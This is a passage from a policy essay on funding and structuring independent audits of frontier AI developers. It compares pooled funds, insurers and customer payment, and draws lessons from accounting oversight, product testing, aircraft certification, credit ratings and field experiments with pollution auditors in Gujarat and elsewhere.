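If only a handful of companies pay, the failure of one could cause a large budget shortfall. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require payment in advance and adequate reserves. Developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over the rate they pay, both while legislators write the law and after it passes.

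### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the assessors. Companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each of these companies would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with what a typical S&P 500 company pays its financial auditors.

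An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use. After a set period, an assessor would have to hand a company's assessments over to another assessor, so that no single relationship could become too valuable. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

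The weak point is that contributions would be voluntary, at least at first. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund with money from its founding members. A company that disliked the results could stop paying, and the administrator would know this when it chose assessors. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.

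Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fund. A publicly accountable body would approve its fees and budget, and neither developers nor auditors would have a role in governing it. Auditors would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator would first check their skills, staffing and security, then compare prices only among those that passed. Developers could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but they couldn't choose a more lenient one.

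Auditors would be paid in stages, for example after handing over the evidence. They would have to use certified staff and follow the approved plan, or justify any changes. They would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures might encourage them to pad reports with trivial faults. The rule about plans should be flexible enough to let auditors pursue unexpected findings.

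The fund would budget separately for different kinds of work, including ordinary audits and a reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto spending from the reserve. In the model of leniency, the reserve raises the chance of detecting leniency, and independent selection reduces what an auditor gains by pleasing the developer.

Auditors would then compete for the administrator's approval, which does little good if the administrator wants to avoid conflict or keeps choosing the same few firms. A fund also leaves the developer in control of access unless the law or the contract requires otherwise. Anthropic says in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluation firms new to working with it. Paying auditors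 through a fund wouldn't remove a clause like that. There is little direct evidence on how pooled funds perform, apart from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Insurers

Insurers could create demand for audits because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurer might refuse to cover an AI developer's liability without an audit, or charge less if the audit goes well. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention because the insurer would choose the auditor and want an accurate assessment.

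Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' precautions outweigh it. One encouraging case is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Trout works for a company that insures AI and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others, so the two papers' arguments for insurers aren't entirely independent.

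Trout doesn't expect useful insurance against AI catastrophes to appear without government action. Insurers have almost no past losses or court cases to learn from, and many would refuse to cover such risks or add many exclusions. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual price of about 6–10% of the maximum payout. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, enough to pay for a serious audit. Probably no insurer would sell cover much above $500 million.

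If the law only required developers to have insurance, the largest could comply by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive has little reason to impose an unwelcome audit on the company that owns it. Trout instead wants to require the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks from a financially strong insurer that isn't a captive. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. If they didn't, the government could force ordinary insurers to share the risk.

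The audited companies would own the mutual insurer that hires the auditors, so this arrangement resembles an auditee-pays model. But each company would also help pay for the others' disasters and would therefore want them to be careful. Trout reports that most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

But the members might also share an interest in keeping standards low. If courts hold a developer liable only when it falls short of normal industry practice, an insurer covering the whole industry can save money by keeping that practice from improving. Trout accepts this point and favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

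Insurers may not be able to judge the risk well enough. Trout concedes that they will struggle to price the risk of one developer's technology relative to another's, but says they can still require particular precautions and charge more to companies operating at larger scale. These measures might slow reckless expansion, but an insurer that can't tell a good safety programme from a bad one will have trouble choosing a good auditor. An insurer also has less reason to care about losses above the policy's limit, and no obvious reason to publish what its auditors find.

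### Business customers

Hospitals and banks that rely on a model could pay for an audit, or refuse to buy the model without one. This works in the car industry, where manufacturers can demand extensive certification from their suppliers. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argue that start-ups and small firms have no such power over large AI developers, which usually offer take-it-or-leave-it terms. Making small customers pay for audits would also discourage them from building products on the models.

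Large customers have more influence, but each would prefer that another pay, because they can all use the results of one good audit. They are also most likely to pay for checks on risks to themselves, such as whether a model will leak their data or make expensive mistakes.

Governments are an exception, since they buy a lot of software and are also meant to serve the public. Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with stricter requirements for areas such as health and defence. They also suggest that public contracts require developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would help create a market for the insurers' audits.

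### What audit fees won't buy

Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any of these payment models. They say there is little empirical evidence on the alternatives and the best arrangement for frontier AI is still unclear, so they call for research. This uncertainty is a good reason not to commit the whole field to insurers or one large fund, but a weaker reason to let developers keep choosing their own auditors, because a developer could already ask an independent body to choose the auditor and still pay for the audit itself.

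Whichever payment model is adopted, fees for regular audits won't fund some important work. If an audit firm spends heavily on a better way to detect hidden capabilities, its rivals may copy the method, and AI companies can hire away the biologists it trains to test models. A developer might pay for a secure testing room on its own premises, but it has little reason to build one for everybody else, and even less to pay for inspectors who might discredit the auditor that just approved its model.

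Governments and philanthropists will therefore have to pay for much of this themselves, or make industry contribute. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration favoured federal support for education, research, prizes, datasets and computing power. It also wanted the government to learn to evaluate models itself, in case private auditors did poor work. Soder and Oueslati ask European governments to use grants and competitions to help build a market of assessors.

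Brundage and colleagues also propose research and pilots to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits possible. The leading developers would have to take part, since auditors can't practise a deep audit without a company to examine. Philanthropists could cover the auditors' costs, so that auditors trying out unfamiliar methods wouldn't depend on fees from the developer.

Most of this spending must begin before a levy or compulsory fund exists, because new auditors need training before they can bid for work. Donors who own AI shares may also be better suited to this spending than to paying for audits. A grant for a testing method that everyone can use gives the donor some influence over which risks auditors study, but little over what they report about a particular company.

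A compulsory fund could later take over part of the cost. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for training, shared methods and tests of auditors' competence, and keeping decisions about these grants separate from decisions about audit contracts. Without a protected budget, an administrator with a backlog of audits would be tempted to postpone training.

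## What audit systems in other industries show

Other industries have already had to find auditors, pay them and decide who should supervise them. Most did so only after a disaster.

| System | What prompted it | Time to build | Who pays | Main source of experts | Notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company audits | Demand from investors, then the 1929 crash | More than 30 years | The audited company | Accounting firms | Enron, 2001 |
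| US oversight of auditors | Enron and other scandals | 11 months to the first inspections | Public companies and brokers, through fees | Audit firms | Doubts about its independence in 2026 |
| Boiler and product testing | Explosions and fires | Decades | Boiler owners and insurers, later manufacturers | Engineers | Faulty breast implants, 2010 |
| US aircraft certification | Early crashes | Decades | Manufacturers, who employ many of the certifiers | Manufacturers | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 |
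| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | Doubts about plants' paperwork, then Three Mile Island | A few years | Plants, through fees | The navy and the industry | Davis-Besse, 2002 |
| Credit ratings | Demand from bond investors | Decades | Investors, later bond issuers | Financial analysts | Mortgage securities, 2007–08 |

### Company audits before Enron

In 1900, fewer than 30% of American public companies hired an outside auditor. By 1933 about 80% did, although no federal law yet required it. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, calculated these shares from the annual reports of 1,528 companies. They estimate that the audit requirement introduced along with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 raised the share by eight percentage points at most. They also found that companies tended to choose auditors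 with many clients, who depended less on any one of them.

This is good evidence that a large audit industry can grow without a legal mandate. The usual explanation is that managers wanted outsiders' money and needed a way to show that their accounts were honest. But the investors who read those audits would themselves lose money if the accounts were false. An AI developer's shareholders have much less reason to insist on an audit of biological risks, because most of the victims of an attack would be other people.

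Congress considered using government auditors. Colonel Arthur Carter, who ran an accounting firm, told a Senate committee in 1933 that public accountants were better equipped for the work than the average government agency (Fritz, 2012). Accountants also pointed out that they were already auditing almost every company on the New York Stock Exchange, so the government would have had to build a workforce that private firms already had. When one senator asked Carter who audited the auditors, he replied, "Our conscience" (SEC Historical Society, *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*).

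For almost 70 years, the SEC had the power to set audit standards and supervise auditors but largely left both to the auditing profession. In 1977 a Senate subcommittee complained that Congress hadn't studied the system thoroughly since creating it, according to the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities (1978). By the 1990s, audit firms were reviewing one another about once every three years, under a scheme funded by the profession.

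### Enron and the oversight board

Enron, an energy company that had used complicated partnerships to hide its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had charged it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in one year, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it audited honestly. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing by the end of August (Lyke, 2002, *Auditing and Its Regulators*). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the audit firm.

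Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. They audited more than 78% of American public companies, and those companies accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales, according to *Public Accounting Firms*, a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency. A shortage of large auditors makes governments reluctant to close one, and frontier AI may have this shortage from the start.

A few weeks before the conviction, GAO told the Senate in *Accounting Profession* (2002) that self-regulation was "broken". It called for a new body with compulsory fees, competitive salaries and no practising accountants on its board. The SEC lacked the experienced staff to do the job alone. About 40% of its staff had left between 1998 and 2001, and in 2000 three-quarters of its examiners had been there for less than three years. GAO therefore preferred a government body that would run itself, and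 worried that a private one would need more supervision than the SEC could provide. Congress nevertheless chose a private body, and in July 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI.

The board began inspecting the four largest firms 11 months later. It was still hiring, so it looked at fewer audits than in a full inspection, and the firms took part voluntarily because it hadn't yet started to register them. Full inspections began in 2004, and the board took three years to inspect all the small firms. The board could move quickly because the audit firms had already trained thousands of people who knew how to examine an audit, and it could afford to hire some of them. A government could introduce similar fees within a year,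 but there is no comparable supply of experienced AI auditors.

The best evidence that the inspections mattered comes from *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015). When a company's profits differ from analysts' forecasts, its share price should move more if investors believe the figures. The researchers measured these movements over three days around each announcement and compared American companies with foreign companies on the same exchanges, whose auditors the board did not yet inspect. After inspections began, American share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to a surprise of a given size. The pattern was similar among small auditors, where the researchers could compare firms the board had already inspected with firms it had not yet inspected.

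The comparison with small auditors helps separate the effect of the inspections from everything else that changed after Enron. But it measures investors' trust, which could rise without audits getting better, and Gipper and colleagues did not try to weigh the benefits against the costs.

### Who controls the board

Public companies and brokers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and were due to pay it $306 million in 2026, according to the SEC (2026). Public companies were to pay about 92% of this. The *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) points out that the board receives nothing directly from Congress, so legislators can't cut its funding through the annual budget.

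Congress can still abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a bill that would have closed the board and given its work to the SEC. The plan failed because a Senate official ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill, as Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports.

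The SEC also appoints the board's members and approves its budget every year. In January 2026 the SEC named four new members, kept only one existing member, and chose a chairman who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms. PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* describes cutting the budget by 9.4%, the staff by 47 positions and the chairman's salary by 52%. According to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026), the board has since approved a further budget cut, from $362.1 million to $350 million in 2027, which the SEC must still review. The SEC is also recruiting its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that this group may replace the board as the main enforcer.

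None of this proves that inspections have become weaker, but the latest results are odd. Inspectors look for audits in which the auditor signed off without enough evidence, whether or not the accounts turned out to be wrong. They found this in 26% of the audits they checked at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, argues that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14–17% for 2025. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but admits this is speculation.

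The firms may have improved. Their rate was also low in 2020, when it was 12% for the four firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps draft findings and the firms' objections to them secret. An AI oversight board could reduce this problem by publishing how many proposed findings it dropped and why, even if it had to keep the details confidential. It would also need protection from whoever approves its budget, and a levy alone doesn't provide that.

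### Boilers and light bulbs

Steam boilers used to explode often enough that their owners had good reason to pay for inspections. In 1866, a year after an explosion at a brewery in Mannheim, about 20 boiler owners in the German state of Baden set up an association to inspect and insure their boilers. A similar association had existed in Manchester since the 1850s. More associations soon formed across Germany, and in the 1870s Prussia began to excuse their members from state inspections. These associations grew into the organisations now known as TÜV, which test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

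Insurers played a similar role in the United States. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago in 1893 to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. The next year, with money from fire insurers, he opened the small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers paid because unsafe wiring cost them money. Manufacturers later took over most of the cost because customers and insurers looked for UL's mark. Brundage and colleagues report that the mark now appears on 22 billion products a year. They say that voluntary demand often wasn't enough to get every manufacturer to test its products, so governments made testing compulsory for many of them.

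Boiler owners and fire insurers could learn quickly whether an inspection was any good, because accidents were common and usually had a cause engineers could find. Insurers could also compare the losses of customers who bought tested products with those of customers who didn't. This history supports relying on insurers for frequent, modest harms, such as faulty AI software that loses a customer's data, much more than for rare catastrophes.

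TÜV organisations have also made serious mistakes since manufacturers became their customers. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality controls of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

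In 2018 a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD declared a mining company's dam stable. The dam collapsed four months later and killed 270 people. Prosecutors allege that the mining company had replaced an earlier consultant who wouldn't declare it stable. If they are right, the company did what Scholl fears AI developers would do in a market of competing verifiers. Unannounced visits would help with the first kind of failure, but they wouldn't stop a company from replacing a consultant who won't sign.

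### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. At first the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to it. In 2009 it switched to letting approved manufacturers select and manage them. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees by the time it was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

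The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change, and the FAA eventually let Boeing approve the system itself. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of Boeing's authorised staff reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared the consequences of reporting a safety concern. These figures don't show how often anyone approved something unsafe, and there is no comparison with government inspectors. But the staff had little to gain by exaggerating, and a system that depends on employees speaking up is unreliable if almost a third of them are afraid to. Boeing also certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, but this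 matters less than it seems to, because the FAA could safely have delegated almost all of those parts if it had kept responsibility for the few that could cause a crash.

The FAA needed engineers who understood the whole aircraft to choose those few parts. Such engineers are hard to keep at an agency that pays less than industry and leaves the most interesting work to others. A government that let AI developers' own staff conduct most tests could lose its expertise in the same way. Liability didn't prevent the failure either, even though the crashes and grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than careful certification would have. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

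### Inspectors who stay on site

Two American industries have government inspectors who work at the companies they supervise, the nearest precedent for the embedded evaluators now starting work at AI developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting resident inspectors to nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each plant has at least two inspectors, who can enter almost any area without notice and may stay for up to seven years. Many learned about reactors in the navy or at other plants. Plants pay for the inspections through fees to the commission, so a plant can't save money by getting rid of a strict inspector.

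Keeping inspectors on site full-time doesn't guarantee that they will notice a problem or that their superiors will act on one. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The resident inspectors had missed it. A few months earlier, the commission had suspected that the reactor had cracks of a kind found at other plants, but let it keep running until February instead of closing it for inspection by the end of December. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the decision. Officials at headquarters made that decision, so moving the resident inspectors more often wouldn't have helped.

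Large banks have many more resident examiners. In 2012, about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, worked at JPMorgan Chase. They didn't stop one of its units from losing about $6 billion on derivatives that year. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left important data about the unit out of its regular reports to the comptroller's office. The regulators' staff missed the trades partly because they relied on the bank to tell them where to look.

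The New York Fed had replaced almost all its examiners at the bank in mid-2011, partly to keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they supervised. *The New York Times* reported that the new team lacked deep knowledge of the bank for a time. The old team might have missed the trades too, but the episode shows that rotation can leave examiners knowing less about the bank they supervise. The comptroller's office normally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. Staggering the moves keeps some experience on the team, and should be possible for AI evaluators if each team has more than two or three people.

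Evidence that examiners become too sympathetic is mostly anecdotal. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia professor, interviewed New York Fed staff about why they had failed to prevent the financial crisis. They described a culture of deference to banks, and one said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

Better evidence comes from banks that state and federal examiners inspect alternately on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded these banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule determines who inspects next, the difference can't be due to federal examiners getting worse banks. State examiners may have had less training, however, which could explain part of the difference. The study also doesn't show that resident examiners become more lenient over time, since these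 examiners visit and leave. It does suggest that a second team from a different institution can reveal leniency that rotation within one institution would miss.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909, and for about 60 years investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' publications. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In 1975 the SEC began officially recognising certain agencies, and regulators increasingly used their ratings to decide how much capital financial firms needed or which bonds they could hold.

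Rating agencies' switch from charging investors to charging issuers created a natural experiment, because Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) not until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying S&P, but the gap disappeared when S&P began charging issuers. Its ratings rose most where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as on bonds that would bring in larger fees. This is some of the clearest evidence that having the auditee pay changes an assessor's conclusions, although it can't show which set of ratings was more accurate.

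Official recognition made the problem worse because a bank that needed top-rated bonds to satisfy its regulator could benefit from a generous rating even if it doubted it. Bond buyers therefore had less reason to complain. The SEC had no proper system for inspecting the agencies it recognised until Congress passed a law in 2006. In 2007, an S&P analyst joked to a colleague that a deal could be "structured by cows and we would rate it".

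The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of those it had rated that highly that year. A law that only requires AI developers to obtain a certificate could create similar demand for certificates, even unreliable ones. The inspections that Hadfield and Clark propose would have to begin as soon as private regulators are licensed, since the 2006 law on rating agencies came too late to prevent the bad ratings.

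### Limits of the comparison

People still write about TÜV and UL because they survived. Voluntary inspection schemes that collapsed after a few years left fewer records and no one to publicize them, so the surviving cases probably make building an audit industry look easier than it is. Well-known failures such as Enron are a skewed sample too, because audits that persuade a company to correct its accounts before publishing them are rarely written about. A funder therefore can't estimate how often new auditing institutions work by counting famous successes and failures.

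Auditors in older industries also had more time to learn, and they had more reliable tests. Accountants can count cash, and an engineer could pump water into a boiler at more than its working pressure and check for leaks. The next boiler would be much like the last. AI auditors have no equally reliable test for whether a model would help someone build a bioweapon, and the model may have changed by the time they finish.

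Several of the failures happened in the parts of older industries that most resembled AI. Enron's partnerships, the 737 MAX's software and the mortgage securities of 2006 were all new or unusually complicated, and the people checking them had little experience of how such things went wrong. The rating agencies' ordinary corporate bond ratings, which drew on decades of data about defaults, proved much more reliable in the financial crisis.

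## Field experiments with auditors and inspectors

When Congress reformed auditing after Enron, investors and audit firms had their own reasons to be more careful, so it's hard to say how much the reform achieved. A field experiment avoids this problem by changing the rules for a randomly chosen group and keeping them the same for everyone else. Economists have run several on the people who check factories and public works.

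### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the smoke and wastewater, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

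But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different audit system on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat $900 per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings by visiting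 unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places.

In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the back-checks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800, and the least accurate quarter got $700. Near the end of that year the engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to find out how honest ordinary audits were.

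Auditors under the old system were not very honest. The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of the reported readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found just 19% in that range and 59% above the limit, so the cluster was not explained by plants cleaning up only as much as the law required. The back-checks also found more plants with very little dust than the auditors had reported. Many auditors seem to have written down a number that was legal but not suspiciously low.

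Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, this fell to about 5%. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with only 14% in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more violations at plants in the new system than at plants in the other. So the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, which is encouraging for a field as short of people as AI auditing.

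### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

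The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often stayed over the limit. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a serious penalty.

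The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might have faded after two years, for example if the back-check engineers had begun to collude with the auditors. About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year under either system.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

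Each of the 233 plants got random assignment, flat fees, back-checks and accuracy pay together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of these measures would have done little alone. An honest audit cost the auditor about $520 more than a typical one, but the new fee was only about $420 higher, so an auditor who cared only about money would have kept the extra fee and gone on inventing numbers. Back-checks alone would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, because plants could still choose whom to hire.

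There is some evidence on the separate parts of the new system. Auditors' pollution readings at plants in the system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at an ordinary plant also seem to have become more accurate at other ordinary plants. The researchers consider this evidence tentative.

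The experiment shows that the whole package can work, but not that a funder could save money by paying for only part of it.

It is also weaker evidence for pooled funds than it first appears. The researchers raised the pool's money themselves, so the plants had no contributions to withhold.

### What the regulator adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they also needed approval from the Gujarat High Court, which had created the audit scheme after farmers sued over waste in an irrigation canal. The court didn't approve it until 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a nonprofit that helped pay for the experiment. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed fee. The board was still assigning auditors this way in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues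 Office Orders* (2020).

The board left out the on-site back-checks. As of 2019, its officials were still reading audit reports instead of sending engineers to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. J-PAL presents the reform as a success without mentioning the omission.

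India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits public bodies, later examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017 to 2019. According to *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution, some of the data didn't match the board's inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total air emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board hadn't raised the missing estimates with the auditors, and the public couldn't see the reports.

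The state also abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of permits the board had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. The CAG's sample included refineries and power stations, so it isn't directly comparable with the textile plants in the experiment. A mismatch may also come from carelessness instead of lying, but without back-checks the board has no good way to tell the difference.

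Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but did not adopt it, partly because they had no existing auditors to assign. In August 2025 the national government issued its own audit rules. These also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes a new agency that will certify auditors and monitor their performance. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

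Designers of an AI audit fund should expect similar pressure to drop back-checks. Random assignment costs almost nothing once the software exists, while back-checks need money and skilled people every year and mostly produce bad news. What happened in Gujarat seems to strengthen the case for giving back-checks a separate budget, like the reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

### Extra inspections

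While the audit experiment was under way, the same researchers tested whether Gujarat could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. They hired recently retired staff from the board and sent them in pairs to a random half of the plants in a larger sample. This roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year per plant, according to a longer report on both trials (Duflo and colleagues, 2013).

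The extra inspections led to more citations but only slightly increased plants' compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes the small effect to poor targeting. The extra inspections went to plants at random, so they found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board assigned itself, which concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. When the board chose, half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the worst could get ten.

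The researchers then built a model of the board's choices and used the experiment to estimate its main parameters. In their simulations, inspecting plants chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure depends on the model, since no trial compared the two directly. They also found that the board had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have helped it choose which ones to inspect.

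The two Gujarat experiments used randomness for different purposes, so their results don't conflict. Assigning auditors at random stops a company from choosing a friendly one, but choosing inspection sites at random wastes visits if the inspector already has a good idea of where the problems are. An AI oversight body could assign auditors by lottery and still let them spend most of their time on the riskiest models, with a few random checks to catch problems that nobody suspected.

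### Public money in Indonesia and Brazil

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The sample was 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Normally a village had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that the auditors would certainly come. Independent engineers later estimated the quantity and price of everything that went into each road, and Olken compared their estimates with the villages' accounts.

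In villages that knew the auditors were coming, the share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to about 20%. The savings more than paid for the audits. But officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have shifted to a form the auditors weren't checking.

Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average this made little difference. The earlier working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Villagers know whether they were paid, but it takes an engineer to tell how much gravel is under the road. Publishing more of an AI developer's safety documents might have similar limits, because outsiders could catch a broken promise about a product they use but probably not a weak test of a capability they have never seen.

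Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose municipalities and audit how they spend federal money, which creates something close to a natural experiment. Some municipalities have been chosen more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and an earlier audit made later legal action about 20% more likely.

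The Brazilian effect is much smaller than the Indonesian one, which was a fall from 28% to 20%, or more than a quarter. The studies measured corruption differently, but the timing of the audits may also matter. The Indonesian officials knew before they spent the money that they would be audited, while Brazilian mayors who had already been audited didn't know whether it would happen again. Using a model, Avis and colleagues concluded that the audits worked mostly by making officials more afraid of consequences other than losing elections, such as prosecution. This is another reason to doubt that audit reports will change much if nobody acts on them.

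### Automatic monitors in China

Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution, and local officials had reason to underreport it because their superiors judged them partly on air quality. The central government then installed automatic monitors that sent it the readings directly. Cities got the monitors at different times. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compares the readings from just before and after the changeover.

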